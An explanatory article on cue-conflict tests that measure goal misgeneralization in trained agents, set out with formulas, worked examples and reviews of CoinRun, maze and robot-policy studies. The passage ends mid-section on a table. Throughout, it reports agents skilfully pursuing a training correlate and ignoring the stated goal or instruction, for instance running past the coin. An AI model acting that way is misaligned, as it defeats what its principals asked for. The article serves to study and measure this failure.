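# Cue-conflict tests of AI agents: the stated goal against features that predicted it in training

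## Goal inputs, correlates and what a cue conflict is

A cue-conflict test checks whether a trained AI agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model acting in a simulated world, follows its goal or a feature that always accompanied the goal in training. For instance, the goal object may always have stood in the same corner or had the same colour. The experimenter sets up situations in which the goal and the feature call for different behaviour, and records which one the agent follows. Good performance in training cannot show this, because an agent that has learned only the feature can perform faultlessly until the two are separated, and then skilfully carry out the wrong task.

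### Policies, rewards and training distributions

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes its environment and chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent observes it again. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In a video game, the observation may be the picture on the screen, the action a button press, and the policy a neural network. A reward is a number that scores what the agent does, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Some policies, particularly in robotics, learn instead by copying recorded demonstrations. Their training replaces the reward with a score for matching the demonstration,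 and the problem described below arises in the same way.

The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. A kind of situation that did not occur in training is out of distribution. To stop an agent from memorising a few levels, designers often use a program to generate a new level at random for each episode. This helps with navigation and obstacles, but the program varies only what its programmer chose to vary. It can produce many mazes with different walls and still put the cheese in the upper right corner of every one. The corner is then a correlate, a feature that coincided with the goal in training but does not define it.

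### Forms of goal input

Some agents always have the same goal. Others have goals that change between episodes, such as a warehouse robot that must fetch whichever item a customer has ordered. These agents need a goal input, a separate input that specifies the goal for the current episode. An ordinary policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in situation s, while a policy with a goal input, π(a | s, g), also depends on the goal g. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise.

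Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared five forms of g on the same tasks, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach one of several objects on a table:

- a target picture, here a close-up image of the object;
- a code, here a list of twenty numbers that are all zero except one, whose position in the list identifies the object;
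- the object's coordinates in space;
- a text description, which an already trained network converts into a list of 512 numbers;
- a mask, an extra image layer that marks where in the camera picture the target is.

The team also sent a small wheeled robot to one of several coloured stickers on the walls of an arena, using a code that in effect named a colour. Written instructions are the usual goal input for language-model agents and vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and an instruction and output movements.

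In the experiments of Shahriar and colleagues, agents learned well when the goal was given as a mask or coordinates, and poorly when it was given as a code, a text description or a target picture. A mask or coordinates give the target's place directly, whereas a code or a description leaves the agent to work out which object it refers to. It seems likely that agents rely more on correlates when the goal input is hard to use, though the team did not test this. The form of the goal input also determines what counts as a correlate. If the input names a colour, the usual place of that colour is a correlate; if the input gives coordinates, the place is the goal and the colour of the object usually found there is the correlate.

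A goal cue is whatever in the agent's observations correctly marks the goal. This is the goal input if there is one, and otherwise the goal object as it appears in the picture.

### An illustration: red on the left, blue on the right

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent stands in a room with a red object and a blue object. At the start of each episode it receives the word "red" or "blue", each equally often, and earns a reward of 1 if it goes to the object of that colour. In every training episode the red object is on the left and the blue one is on the right. Eventually the agent earns the reward every time.

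Two rules would produce this record. The colour rule is "go to the object of the named colour". The side rule is "on 'red' go left, on 'blue' go right".

| Layout | Word | Colour rule | Side rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (red left, blue right) | "red" | left, reward 1 | left, reward 1 |
| Training (red left, blue right) | "blue" | right, reward 1 | right, reward 1 |
| Swapped (blue left, red right) | "red" | right, reward 1 | left, reward 0 |
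| Swapped (blue left, red right) | "blue" | left, reward 1 | right, reward 0 |

In the training layout the two rules earn the same reward in every episode, so more training of the same sort gives no reason to prefer one over the other. This is underspecification, where the training data and reward fit several rules equally well and so do not settle which one the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of solution that the network and the training method favour, and on accidents such as the parameters' random starting values. The intended rule has no built-in advantage, and the side rule may well be easier to learn because it does not require the agent to recognise colours.

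An episode with the objects swapped is a conflict trial, because the goal cue (the word) and the correlate (the usual side) now call for different behaviour. An agent told "red" follows the word's meaning if it walks right and the usual side if it walks left.

An agent following the side rule still uses the instruction, but it treats the word as the name of a place. If it ignored the word and always went left, it would earn the reward in only half of the training episodes, and training would soon change that habit. Changing the word from "red" to "blue" in the training layout can't show which rule the agent follows, because both rules predict that it will change direction. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to move the objects.

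In this example the mismatch rate, the share of training episodes in which the correlate and the goal disagree, is zero. If the objects instead swapped places in one training episode out of fifty, the mismatch rate would be 2%. The side rule would then earn 98% of the available reward and the colour rule would earn all of it, so training would favour the colour rule by two percentage points. Experiments are needed to show whether such a small margin is enough.

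### Agents with a fixed goal and agents with a goal input

The best-known conflict tests used agents that have no goal input. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, and on a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The policy receives only the pixels of the screen. The goal is the same in every episode, and the coin or the cheese in the picture is the goal cue. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the researchers moved them, the agents often went to the old location.

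Other tests use agents that do have a goal input, as in the red and blue example. These include agents in grid worlds (simple worlds made of square cells), language-model agents and robots that follow instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, a language-model agent was given a written prompt and moved through grid worlds, and a key that no longer opened anything still systematically influenced its behaviour.

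We can't assume that results from the fixed-goal games carry over to agents with a goal input. Training on a fixed goal never requires the agent to tell one goal from another. In the CoinRun training levels, a policy that always runs right and deals with the obstacles on the way earns the full reward, so nothing in training rewards it for detecting the coin. In the red and blue example, an agent that ignores the word loses half its reward. A policy with a goal input must therefore have formed some link between that input and its behaviour. The link may be the right one, which would make the agent more robust than a CoinRun agent, or it may connect the word to the wrong thing.

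The agents also differ in what they learned before the task. For a policy trained only on the game, a coin has no significance beyond the reward that came with it. A language model has been trained on many texts containing the word "red" before it is placed in a grid world, so its understanding of the word does not depend on the episodes in which red was always on the left. This prior learning could make the agent more likely to follow the goal cue, but it could also introduce other correlates from data the experimenter did not choose.

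Finally, the grounds for calling a lost conflict an error are much stronger when the agent has a goal input. The CoinRun agent's designers expressed the goal of collecting the coin only through the reward, which the policy does not receive as an input, so when the coin moves, its observations do not include the intended goal. An agent with a goal input receives the intended goal when it acts and still goes elsewhere.

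Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, built an environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as a goal input would. If so, even a fixed-goal agent has, in effect, a goal input that nobody designed. This was a workshop paper on a single simple environment, so the idea is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

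### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though training correctly rewarded the intended one. It differs from cases in which the designers chose a bad reward and the agent exploited the flaw. In a capability failure, the agent behaves incompetently in new situations, getting stuck, wandering or dying.

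Shah and colleagues show both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, a partner always visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the partner skilfully past the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward. It scored worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have ended near zero.

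In the red and blue example, an agent that circles aimlessly after the swap shows a capability failure. An agent that is told "red" and goes straight to the blue object on the left seems to show goal misgeneralization, although the formal definitions require more than one such instance.

### The precedent: shape against texture in image classification

Researchers had already used conflict tests on image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either class, people gave the shape's class 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional neural network (CNN). After training on photographs restyled with the textures of random paintings, the same network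 gave the shape's class 81% of the time.

The original conclusion was that CNNs trained on the ImageNet photo collection are strongly biased towards texture, but later work has weakened it considerably. One problem is that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), ResNet-50's preference for texture rose with the amount of background texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised shape scores substantially across 86 networks. However, the background does not fully explain the texture bias. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), a conventionally trained ResNet-50 remained fairly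 texture-biased until the background was completely clear, and even then leaned only slightly towards shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one feature at a time in ordinary pictures, instead of forcing a choice between cues, and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They concede that shuffling introduces its own artefacts, so the 28% may overstate how much the network relies on local shape. Their distinction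 between preference and reliance still seems sound, because a network may pick a cue in a conflict only because it is more conspicuous, without depending on it in normal pictures.

The newest reassessment of the score, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the 2018 pictures, which are still the de facto standard, are hard for both people and networks to recognise. When CNNs could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The usual score is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

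The comparison with agents is limited because Geirhos and colleagues told their human participants that there was no right answer, while there is one for an agent that has been given an instruction. But balancing the cues is a problem in tests of agents too. If the red object in the example were a speck and the left side of the room were brightly lit, an agent might go left only because it failed to see the red object.

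## How a conflict test is built and scored

To build a conflict test, the experimenter chooses a correlate, ties it to the goal throughout training, confirms that the trained agent is competent, and then tests the agent in situations where the goal cue and the correlate no longer go together. The last step needs more than conflict trials, because an agent that follows the correlate in a conflict trial may never have learned to use the goal cue, or it may use the cue but give the correlate more weight.

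### Choosing a correlate and tying it to the goal

The correlate has to be something that the agent can perceive and that the experimenter can move, remove or reverse while the task stays solvable. Places and colours usually meet these conditions. The experimenter also has to describe the correlate exactly, because features tend to occur together. In the CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was at the right-hand end next to a wall, so an agent could reach it equally well by going right or by going to the wall. To tell these rules apart, the team also ran the agents in levels with an end wall they could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it, whereas one that has only learned to go right should walk through and keep going.

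During training, the relationship between the goal and the feature that predicts it stays fixed, while as much else as possible varies. Langosco and colleagues typically generated 100,000 levels. This variation matters because if an agent has only memorised its levels, we can't learn anything about its goal from its failure in a new one.

Some experimenters leave a few exceptions in the training data. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in scenes that each allowed three tasks, such as picking up a can of Coke, Sprite or Fanta. In most scenes they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each other task. The most common task in those scenes was the wrong one in 2 of 22 demonstrations, a mismatch rate of about 9%.

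### What following the correlate costs in training

Suppose that the mismatch rate is e, and that an agent following the correlate loses a reward R in every episode where the correlate and the goal disagree. Compared with an agent that follows the goal, it loses on average

cost per episode = e × R

If e is zero, the agent loses no reward, however large R is. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 and is the only source of reward, so R = 10. If the coin is away from its usual place in 2% of levels (e = 0.02), an agent that always runs to the end loses an average of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per episode. This slightly overstates the loss, because the agent sometimes runs into the coin by accident. If that happens with probability b, the average loss is e × R × (1 − b).

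The agent's average loss is only 0.2 because it loses the whole reward of 10 in one episode out of fifty. A training set of 100,000 levels would contain 2,000 levels of this kind. Langosco and colleagues found that this was enough to improve the agents' behaviour greatly in CoinRun.

Whether a small cost is enough depends on how close training comes to the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a formal version of this point. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, which here means pursuing whatever the correlate points to, and scale the rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can fall short of the best possible true reward by more than a chosen margin C. In all other levels that matter for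 the theorem, every ideal policy for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true goal. The theorem uses three further quantities:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, which corresponds to the mismatch rate;
- β is their share after deployment;
- ε is the tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average reward training may stop.

If α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and falls short of the best true reward there by more than β × C. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For CoinRun with 2% of coins moved, the loss is 0.2 out of 10, or 0.02 when the maximum reward is scaled to 1. If training accepts any policy that earns 98% of the attainable reward,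 it can't rule out an agent that only runs to the end.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they don't model which policies a network tends to learn, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce this one.

Following the correlate can even earn more reward than following the goal cue if the goal cue is hard to read. Suppose an agent that follows the goal cue misreads it in 3% of episodes and loses the reward each time. If the correlate mismatches the goal in 2% of episodes, following the correlate earns more. The best policy would use the goal cue when it is clear and the correlate when it is not. This policy is sensible, but an agent that has learned it will fail conflict trials in which the experimenter has made the goal cue faint.

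### Confirming competence

A conflict test is informative only if the agent can do the task. Researchers usually check this by running the agent in new levels of the same kind as the training levels, where the cues still agree. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck in such levels.

A competence check should measure more than whether the agent eventually reaches its goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes to find an object such as a yellow line. Even an agent that moved at random usually hit an object before the limit of 500 moves, so they measured competence by the number of moves, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They note that this average can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels in 4 moves but gets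 stuck in the rest could average 200, though they rarely saw this.

The agent must also be able to make the movements that a conflict trial requires. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot had to pick one of two objects by colour or by position. The combinations of instruction and layout were new, but every object and every location had appeared in training, so an unfamiliar movement could not explain a wrong choice.

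The agent must not have encountered the test situations in training, and it must stop learning before the test begins. Otherwise the conflict trials become training episodes in which the feature often fails to predict the goal.

### The four test conditions

A complete test runs the agent in four conditions. In the room with a red object and a blue object, where red was always on the left in training, an agent told "red" would meet the following layouts:

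| Condition | Layout | Colour rule | Side rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | red left, blue right | goes left | goes left |
| Goal cue alone | red ahead, blue behind, nothing to the sides | goes to red | no prediction |
| Correlate alone | two grey objects, left and right | no preference | goes left |
| Cues in conflict | blue left, red right | goes right | goes left |

Removing one cue while leaving the other intact takes some care. Here, deleting the word would not create the "correlate alone" condition, because the side rule depends on the word too. Painting both objects grey keeps the word but gives it nothing to refer to. In other tests the correlate is the familiar scene itself, and deleting the instruction works well. Some correlates can't be removed; every maze has an upper right corner, for example, so a mouse that learned to run there can always do so. The experimenter could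 instead start the mouse in that corner, so that the old habit doesn't move it.

Comparing results across the conditions separates agents that would look the same in a conflict trial alone. An agent that succeeds with the goal cue alone but fails when the cues conflict uses the goal cue but gives it less weight than the correlate. An agent that fails with the goal cue alone does not use that cue, provided that it succeeds when the cues agree and that the new layout is no harder. If the agent also reliably heads for the usual place when only the correlate is present, the correlate is enough to drive its behaviour.

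Fang and colleagues ran something close to all four conditions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. One of the models they tested was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. On the tasks that vary the position of objects, it succeeded in 98.8% of episodes with the usual instruction in the usual scene. Without any instruction, it completed the usual task in 68.2%. When the team asked for a different object in the familiar scene, π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 24.4% of episodes and the old task in 56.9%. When they removed the old target from the scene and kept the new instruction, success on the new instruction rose to 54.4%.

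This suggests that π0.5 uses the instruction but often gives the scene more weight. However, some of the 54.4% may be accidental, because a robot that grabs whatever is left will sometimes grab the right object. Running the same cleared scenes without an instruction would show how often that happens.

The "correlate alone" condition is also open to the objection that no behaviour in it is clearly wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* reports that a robot told to put a lemon in a basket, with no lemon present, grasped at another object or at empty space. It warns against treating this as proof of a reasoning failure, because the instruction assumed there was a lemon. The condition is best used to find out what drives the agent, not to count errors.

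### Outcomes and scores

Each conflict trial ends in one of three ways. The agent reaches the goal, it reaches the correlate's target (the place or object that the correlate points to), or it reaches neither. The basic scores are the shares of all episodes that end in each way, and they should add up to 100%. A fourth score, the goal-following share, leaves out the episodes that reached neither:

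goal-following share = episodes that reached the goal / (episodes that reached the goal + episodes that reached the correlate's target)

Scores on a conflict test are shares of choices only if each episode counts toward one object. Fang and colleagues count an instruction as grounded if the gripper touches the named object at any point, whether or not the robot finishes the task. In their spatial conflict tests, a model called π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of episodes and the old target in 37.1%. These figures total 108%, so the robot must have touched both objects in some episodes. The overlap doesn't make the measure wrong, but neither figure is a share of choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided double counting by ending the episode as soon as the agent reached either object.

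Like the usual shape score for image classifiers, the goal-following share is a ratio and can hide incompetence. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* uses a similar score, the share of a robot's grasp attempts that go to an unsuitable object, and excludes aborted attempts. A robot that freezes in most episodes would be scored only on the few in which it moved.

A "neither" outcome may result from the conflict itself rather than from a lack of capability. In the colour and position test, π0.5 frequently stopped early. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* hypothesises that the instruction and the scene called for opposite movements, which cancelled out and left the arm almost still. If "neither" outcomes are much more common in the conflict condition than in the other three, the conflict is probably the cause.

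For agents with a goal input, it also helps to break the outcomes down by instruction. Fang and colleagues do this for their physical robot in a table with a row for each instruction and a column for each action, including one for no clear action. When they asked for the left-hand cup of three, the robot went for the middle one, which it had practised, in 8 of 10 trials.

### Correcting for accidental successes

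An agent can reach the goal by accident. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin usually lies between the agent and the end of the level, so an agent that only runs right will pass it and sometimes touch it. The base rate b is the probability of reaching the goal this way. Langosco and colleagues estimated it by making the coin invisible and recording how often the agent would still have collected it.

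If h is the observed rate of reaching the goal, the corrected rate is

w = (h − b) / (1 − b)

The formula assumes that in a share w of episodes the agent pursues the goal and always reaches it, and that in the rest it ignores the goal cue and reaches the goal by accident with probability b. The observed rate is then h = w + (1 − w) × b, and solving for w gives the correction. Examiners correct multiple-choice tests for guessing in the same way.

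The assumption that a goal-seeking agent always arrives can fail. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent on its way to a visible one stepped on it first about 20% of the time. Even an agent with a complete preference for one of two objects would therefore pick it up first in only about 80% of runs. If a is the success rate of an agent that always pursues the goal, the formula becomes

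w = (h − b) / (a − b)

If an agent reaches the preferred object first in 80% of runs and b = 20%, the simple formula gives 75%. The version with a = 80% gives 100%, which is correct for an agent that never pursued any other object.

The value of b must also reflect how the agent ignores the goal. With two objects, a guessing agent reaches the goal half of the time, while an agent that follows the correlate in a well-designed conflict trial almost never does. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* uses the guessing rate of 50% as its baseline. One model in the paper, GR00T-N1.6, picked the right object in only 5% of trials with a colour instruction. Putting these numbers into the formula gives w = −90%, which cannot be a share of episodes. A score so far below chance does show that the model was not guessing and that something consistently steered the robot to the wrong object.

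More fundamentally, an agent may weigh both cues in every episode, going to the coin if it is close and to the end of the level otherwise. In that case w still usefully summarises how often the agent reaches the goal other than by accident, but it doesn't describe two separate modes of behaviour.

### A worked example

The following counts are invented. Two agents, A and B, have learned to fetch the named object in the red and blue room. An experimenter runs each agent for 200 episodes in every condition, using the words "red" and "blue" equally often.

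| Condition | Outcomes, in order | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | named object, other object, neither | 192, 2, 6 | 190, 3, 7 |
| Goal cue alone | named object, other object, neither | 170, 18, 12 | 95, 91, 14 |
| Correlate alone | usual side, other side, neither | 150, 38, 12 | 184, 5, 11 |
| Conflict | named object, object on the usual side, neither | 50, 130, 20 | 22, 160, 18 |

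Both agents are competent, but in most conflict episodes they reach the correlate's target instead of the goal. Agent A reaches the goal in 25% of these episodes, the correlate's target in 65% and neither in 10%. Its goal-following share is 50/180, or 28%. Agent B reaches the goal in 11%, the correlate's target in 80% and neither in 9%, and its share is 22/182, or 12%.

To find the base rate, the experimenter makes the named object invisible in the conflict layout. Each agent then passes through its position in 20 of 200 episodes, so b = 10%. For agent A, w = (0.25 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 17%. For agent B, w = (0.11 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 1%, so it succeeds barely more often than it would by accident.

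The "goal cue alone" row explains the difference. When neither object is at the usual side, agent A reaches the named one in 170 of the 188 episodes in which it reaches an object. It treats the word as a colour, but in a conflict it mostly goes to the usual side. Agent B reaches the named object in 95 of 186 such episodes, no better than guessing. It treats the word as the name of a place and doesn't use the colours. The two agents could well need different remedies, since agent B has yet to learn what the word means.

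With 200 episodes, a 95% confidence interval for w runs from about 9% to 24% for agent A and from below zero to about 8% for agent B, allowing for chance variation in both h and b.

### Controls

An experimenter should vary the goal's side and distance so that neither favours one cue. Suppose an agent responds to conflict by always turning left. In the swapped room this is wrong when the word is "red" and right when it is "blue", so the agent gets a goal-following share of 50%. The agent is following neither cue, but its score suggests an even balance between them. Scoring each instruction separately reveals the bias. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning*, a robot model called Being-H0.5 scored 100% when the instruction named the top object and 30% when it named the bottom one. The 65% average would suggest modest competence and hide a preference for the top object. Distance needs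 balancing because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which gives an undecided agent a reason to take the nearer object.

If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse that wants the corner will collect the cheese anyway. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, this is a non-distinguishing level, so it doesn't belong in a conflict test. In a maze test where the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red line, Langosco and colleagues left out the trials in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead changed the maze generator to remove dead ends, so there was always a way round. Changing the mazes seems preferable, because leaving out trials also leaves out certain kinds of layout.

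The two cues should be equally easy to perceive. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the original gem and line maze, shrinking the image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent received it made the line vanish in about half of the levels, but the gem in only about 20%, so in many trials the agent had no line to choose. They redrew both objects in matching pure colours and kept the mazes small enough for the shapes to remain visible.

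If the mismatch rate was zero, every conflict trial is new to the agent, and it may do badly for that reason alone. A test that is just as new but contains no conflict controls for this. When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene, the instructions were as unfamiliar as before, so their novelty can't explain why success rose. It also helps to run a test with no visible object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some agents still reached an invisible object in 38 moves on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so these agents had some way of searching without seeing the goal.

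**Training seeds.** A seed is the number that sets a training run's random choices, such as the network's starting values. Retraining with another seed can change which cue the agent follows, so thousands of test episodes with one trained agent measure that agent precisely but give little evidence about what the training method tends to produce. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for most of their comparisons, and 512 for one, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Robot researchers can rarely train so many. Fang and colleagues tested publicly released models in simulation, so their results apply to those particular models.

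**Confidence intervals.** Every share should have a confidence interval, particularly in tests on physical robots. If a robot follows the instruction in 2 of 10 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so the robot might almost never follow the instruction or might follow it half the time. If the claim is about a training method, the interval should reflect differences between training runs, not just between episodes.

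The four experimental studies used different combinations of these controls:

| Study | Check on accidental success | Path, visibility and novelty | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | invisible coin | left out trials with the red line in the way; no test levels in training | several training seeds; 95% intervals in an analysis of 950 game images |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | invisible object, reached first in about 20% of runs | no dead ends; matched objects; tests with one object or none | 100 to 512 seeds, 1,000 test levels per agent |
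| Fang and colleagues | runs without an instruction | old target removed; object positions varied on the physical robot | 50 trials per simulated task, 10 per instruction on the robot |
| *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* | 50% guessing rate | all objects and locations familiar from training | one score per model and instruction |

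## The goal object against its usual place: CoinRun and the cheese maze

The simplest conflict test moves the goal object from where it always stood in training. Langosco and colleagues ran this test in two games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels.

### How the CoinRun agent learned

In CoinRun, the character starts at the left of a level, and the episode ends when it touches the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but at test it was placed at a random location the character could reach.

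The team trained the agent for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second output of the same network, and it estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current situation onwards. After each action, the algorithm compares what happened with the critic's estimate. In its simplest form, the comparison is

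δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which the team set to 0.999. Training makes the action more likely in that situation if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

In CoinRun, r is zero until the character touches the coin, so for most of a level the actor learns from changes in the critic's estimate. If the character is certain to arrive, a coin 100 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, and a coin 10 steps away is worth about 9.90. The risk of dying also shrinks as fewer obstacles remain. The estimate therefore rises as the character moves right, and training reinforces moving right. The critic can use any feature that shows how close the end of the level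 is, even if it doesn't detect the coin.

After training, the agent reliably reached the end of the training levels and collected the coin. In the test levels it still handled the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The behaviour was consistent across several training seeds.

### Moving right or going to the wall

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately to see whether each had learned to favour the coin, the end wall or moving right.

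The team took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no measurable difference at any stage. The team also computed which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though the coin occasionally stood out, and they concede that the coin might still have had some influence.

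To test the actor, they used the levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes, and every time it went through and kept moving right. If the true rate were 97%, this would happen only about 3% of the time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually stood in training, so the agent moved on to places where the estimate was lower.

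An agent heading for the wall would have stopped there or turned back, so the test is evidence against "go to the wall". The agent's rule could still be either "move right" or something like "go to the far right of whatever is visible", since both would produce the same behaviour.

The actor and the critic shared the layers that process the image, yet they learned to rely on different correlates. One plausible reason is that the actor learns only which actions raised the critic's estimate. In the training levels, that was nearly always moving right, so the actor never had to learn what the estimate depended on. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. This also means that an experimenter can't tell which cue a policy follows by examining only the critic.

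### DeepMind's replication

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that had a memory. The original agent had no memory and saw one frame at a time. They trained the new network with 10 random seeds, kept the best-performing version from each run, and tested each on 1,000 episodes in unseen levels. When they put the coin in the middle of the level, these agents also typically went past it to the end. The failure is therefore not specific to PPO or to agents without memory.

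They then made the coin invisible. The agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost exactly the same average reward as before, which suggests that they collected coins only when they happened to run into them. This test measures the base rate directly, because it removes only the sight of the coin and keeps the same trained agent, with the same survival skill and movement habits.

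Langosco and colleagues got a slightly different result from their own invisible-coin baseline. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The PPO agents may therefore have kept some attraction to the coin, but any such attraction was weak, because they still generally ran past it.

### Why a 59% success rate can mean almost nothing

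Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the standard way, again on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, before testing their own remedy, ACE. On 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. Taken without a baseline, this rate suggests that the agent had partly learned to go for the coin.

For comparison, they wrote a simple policy that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Treating this figure as the base rate b and using the correction for accidental successes gives

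w = (0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550) ≈ 0.08

so the agent would have pursued the coin in about 8% of levels. If an agent that always sought the coin got it in only 90% of levels, because it sometimes died on the way, the estimate would be 3.63 / (90 − 55.50), or about 11%.

However, a true base rate would come from an agent that survives as well as the trained one but ignores the coin. The scripted policy that scored 55.50% can't avoid monsters or lava, and it gets stuck, so it probably reaches fewer of the places where a coin might be. Suppose it survives long enough to get as far as the coin in 90% of levels, and the trained agent does so in 96%. If their paths are otherwise equally likely to touch the coin, the trained agent would collect it in 55.50 × 96/90, or 59.2%, of levels without aiming for it. These survival rates are invented, but they show that a small difference in survival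 could account for the whole gap.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same explanation for the extra 3.63 points, that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. They also show a level in which it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. This behavior is hard to reconcile with an agent that seeks the coin, but one level can't establish how common it is.

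The gap is probably not due to chance. If the scripted policy ran on as many levels as the agent, random variation between levels would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.6 points. But the comparison changes both the ability to survive and any interest in the coin. The 59.13% figure also comes from one trained agent, so it doesn't show how much the rate varies between training runs. It isn't comparable with the rates in the original experiment either, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline.

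### Does the CoinRun network represent the coin?

An agent might run past the coin because it gives the coin little weight, or because nothing in its network represents the coin by the time it chooses an action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the second explanation in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, a study of whether agents could ask for help.

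They trained a standard CoinRun agent with PPO, and an expert agent on levels with randomly placed coins. In those same levels, a controller learned when to use each agent's action. One version of the controller received the game image, and the other received only the standard agent's internal representation of that image, meaning the values computed inside that agent's network.

| Input to the controller | Expert's action used, coin present | Expert's action used, coin absent |
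|---|---|---|
| game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| standard agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

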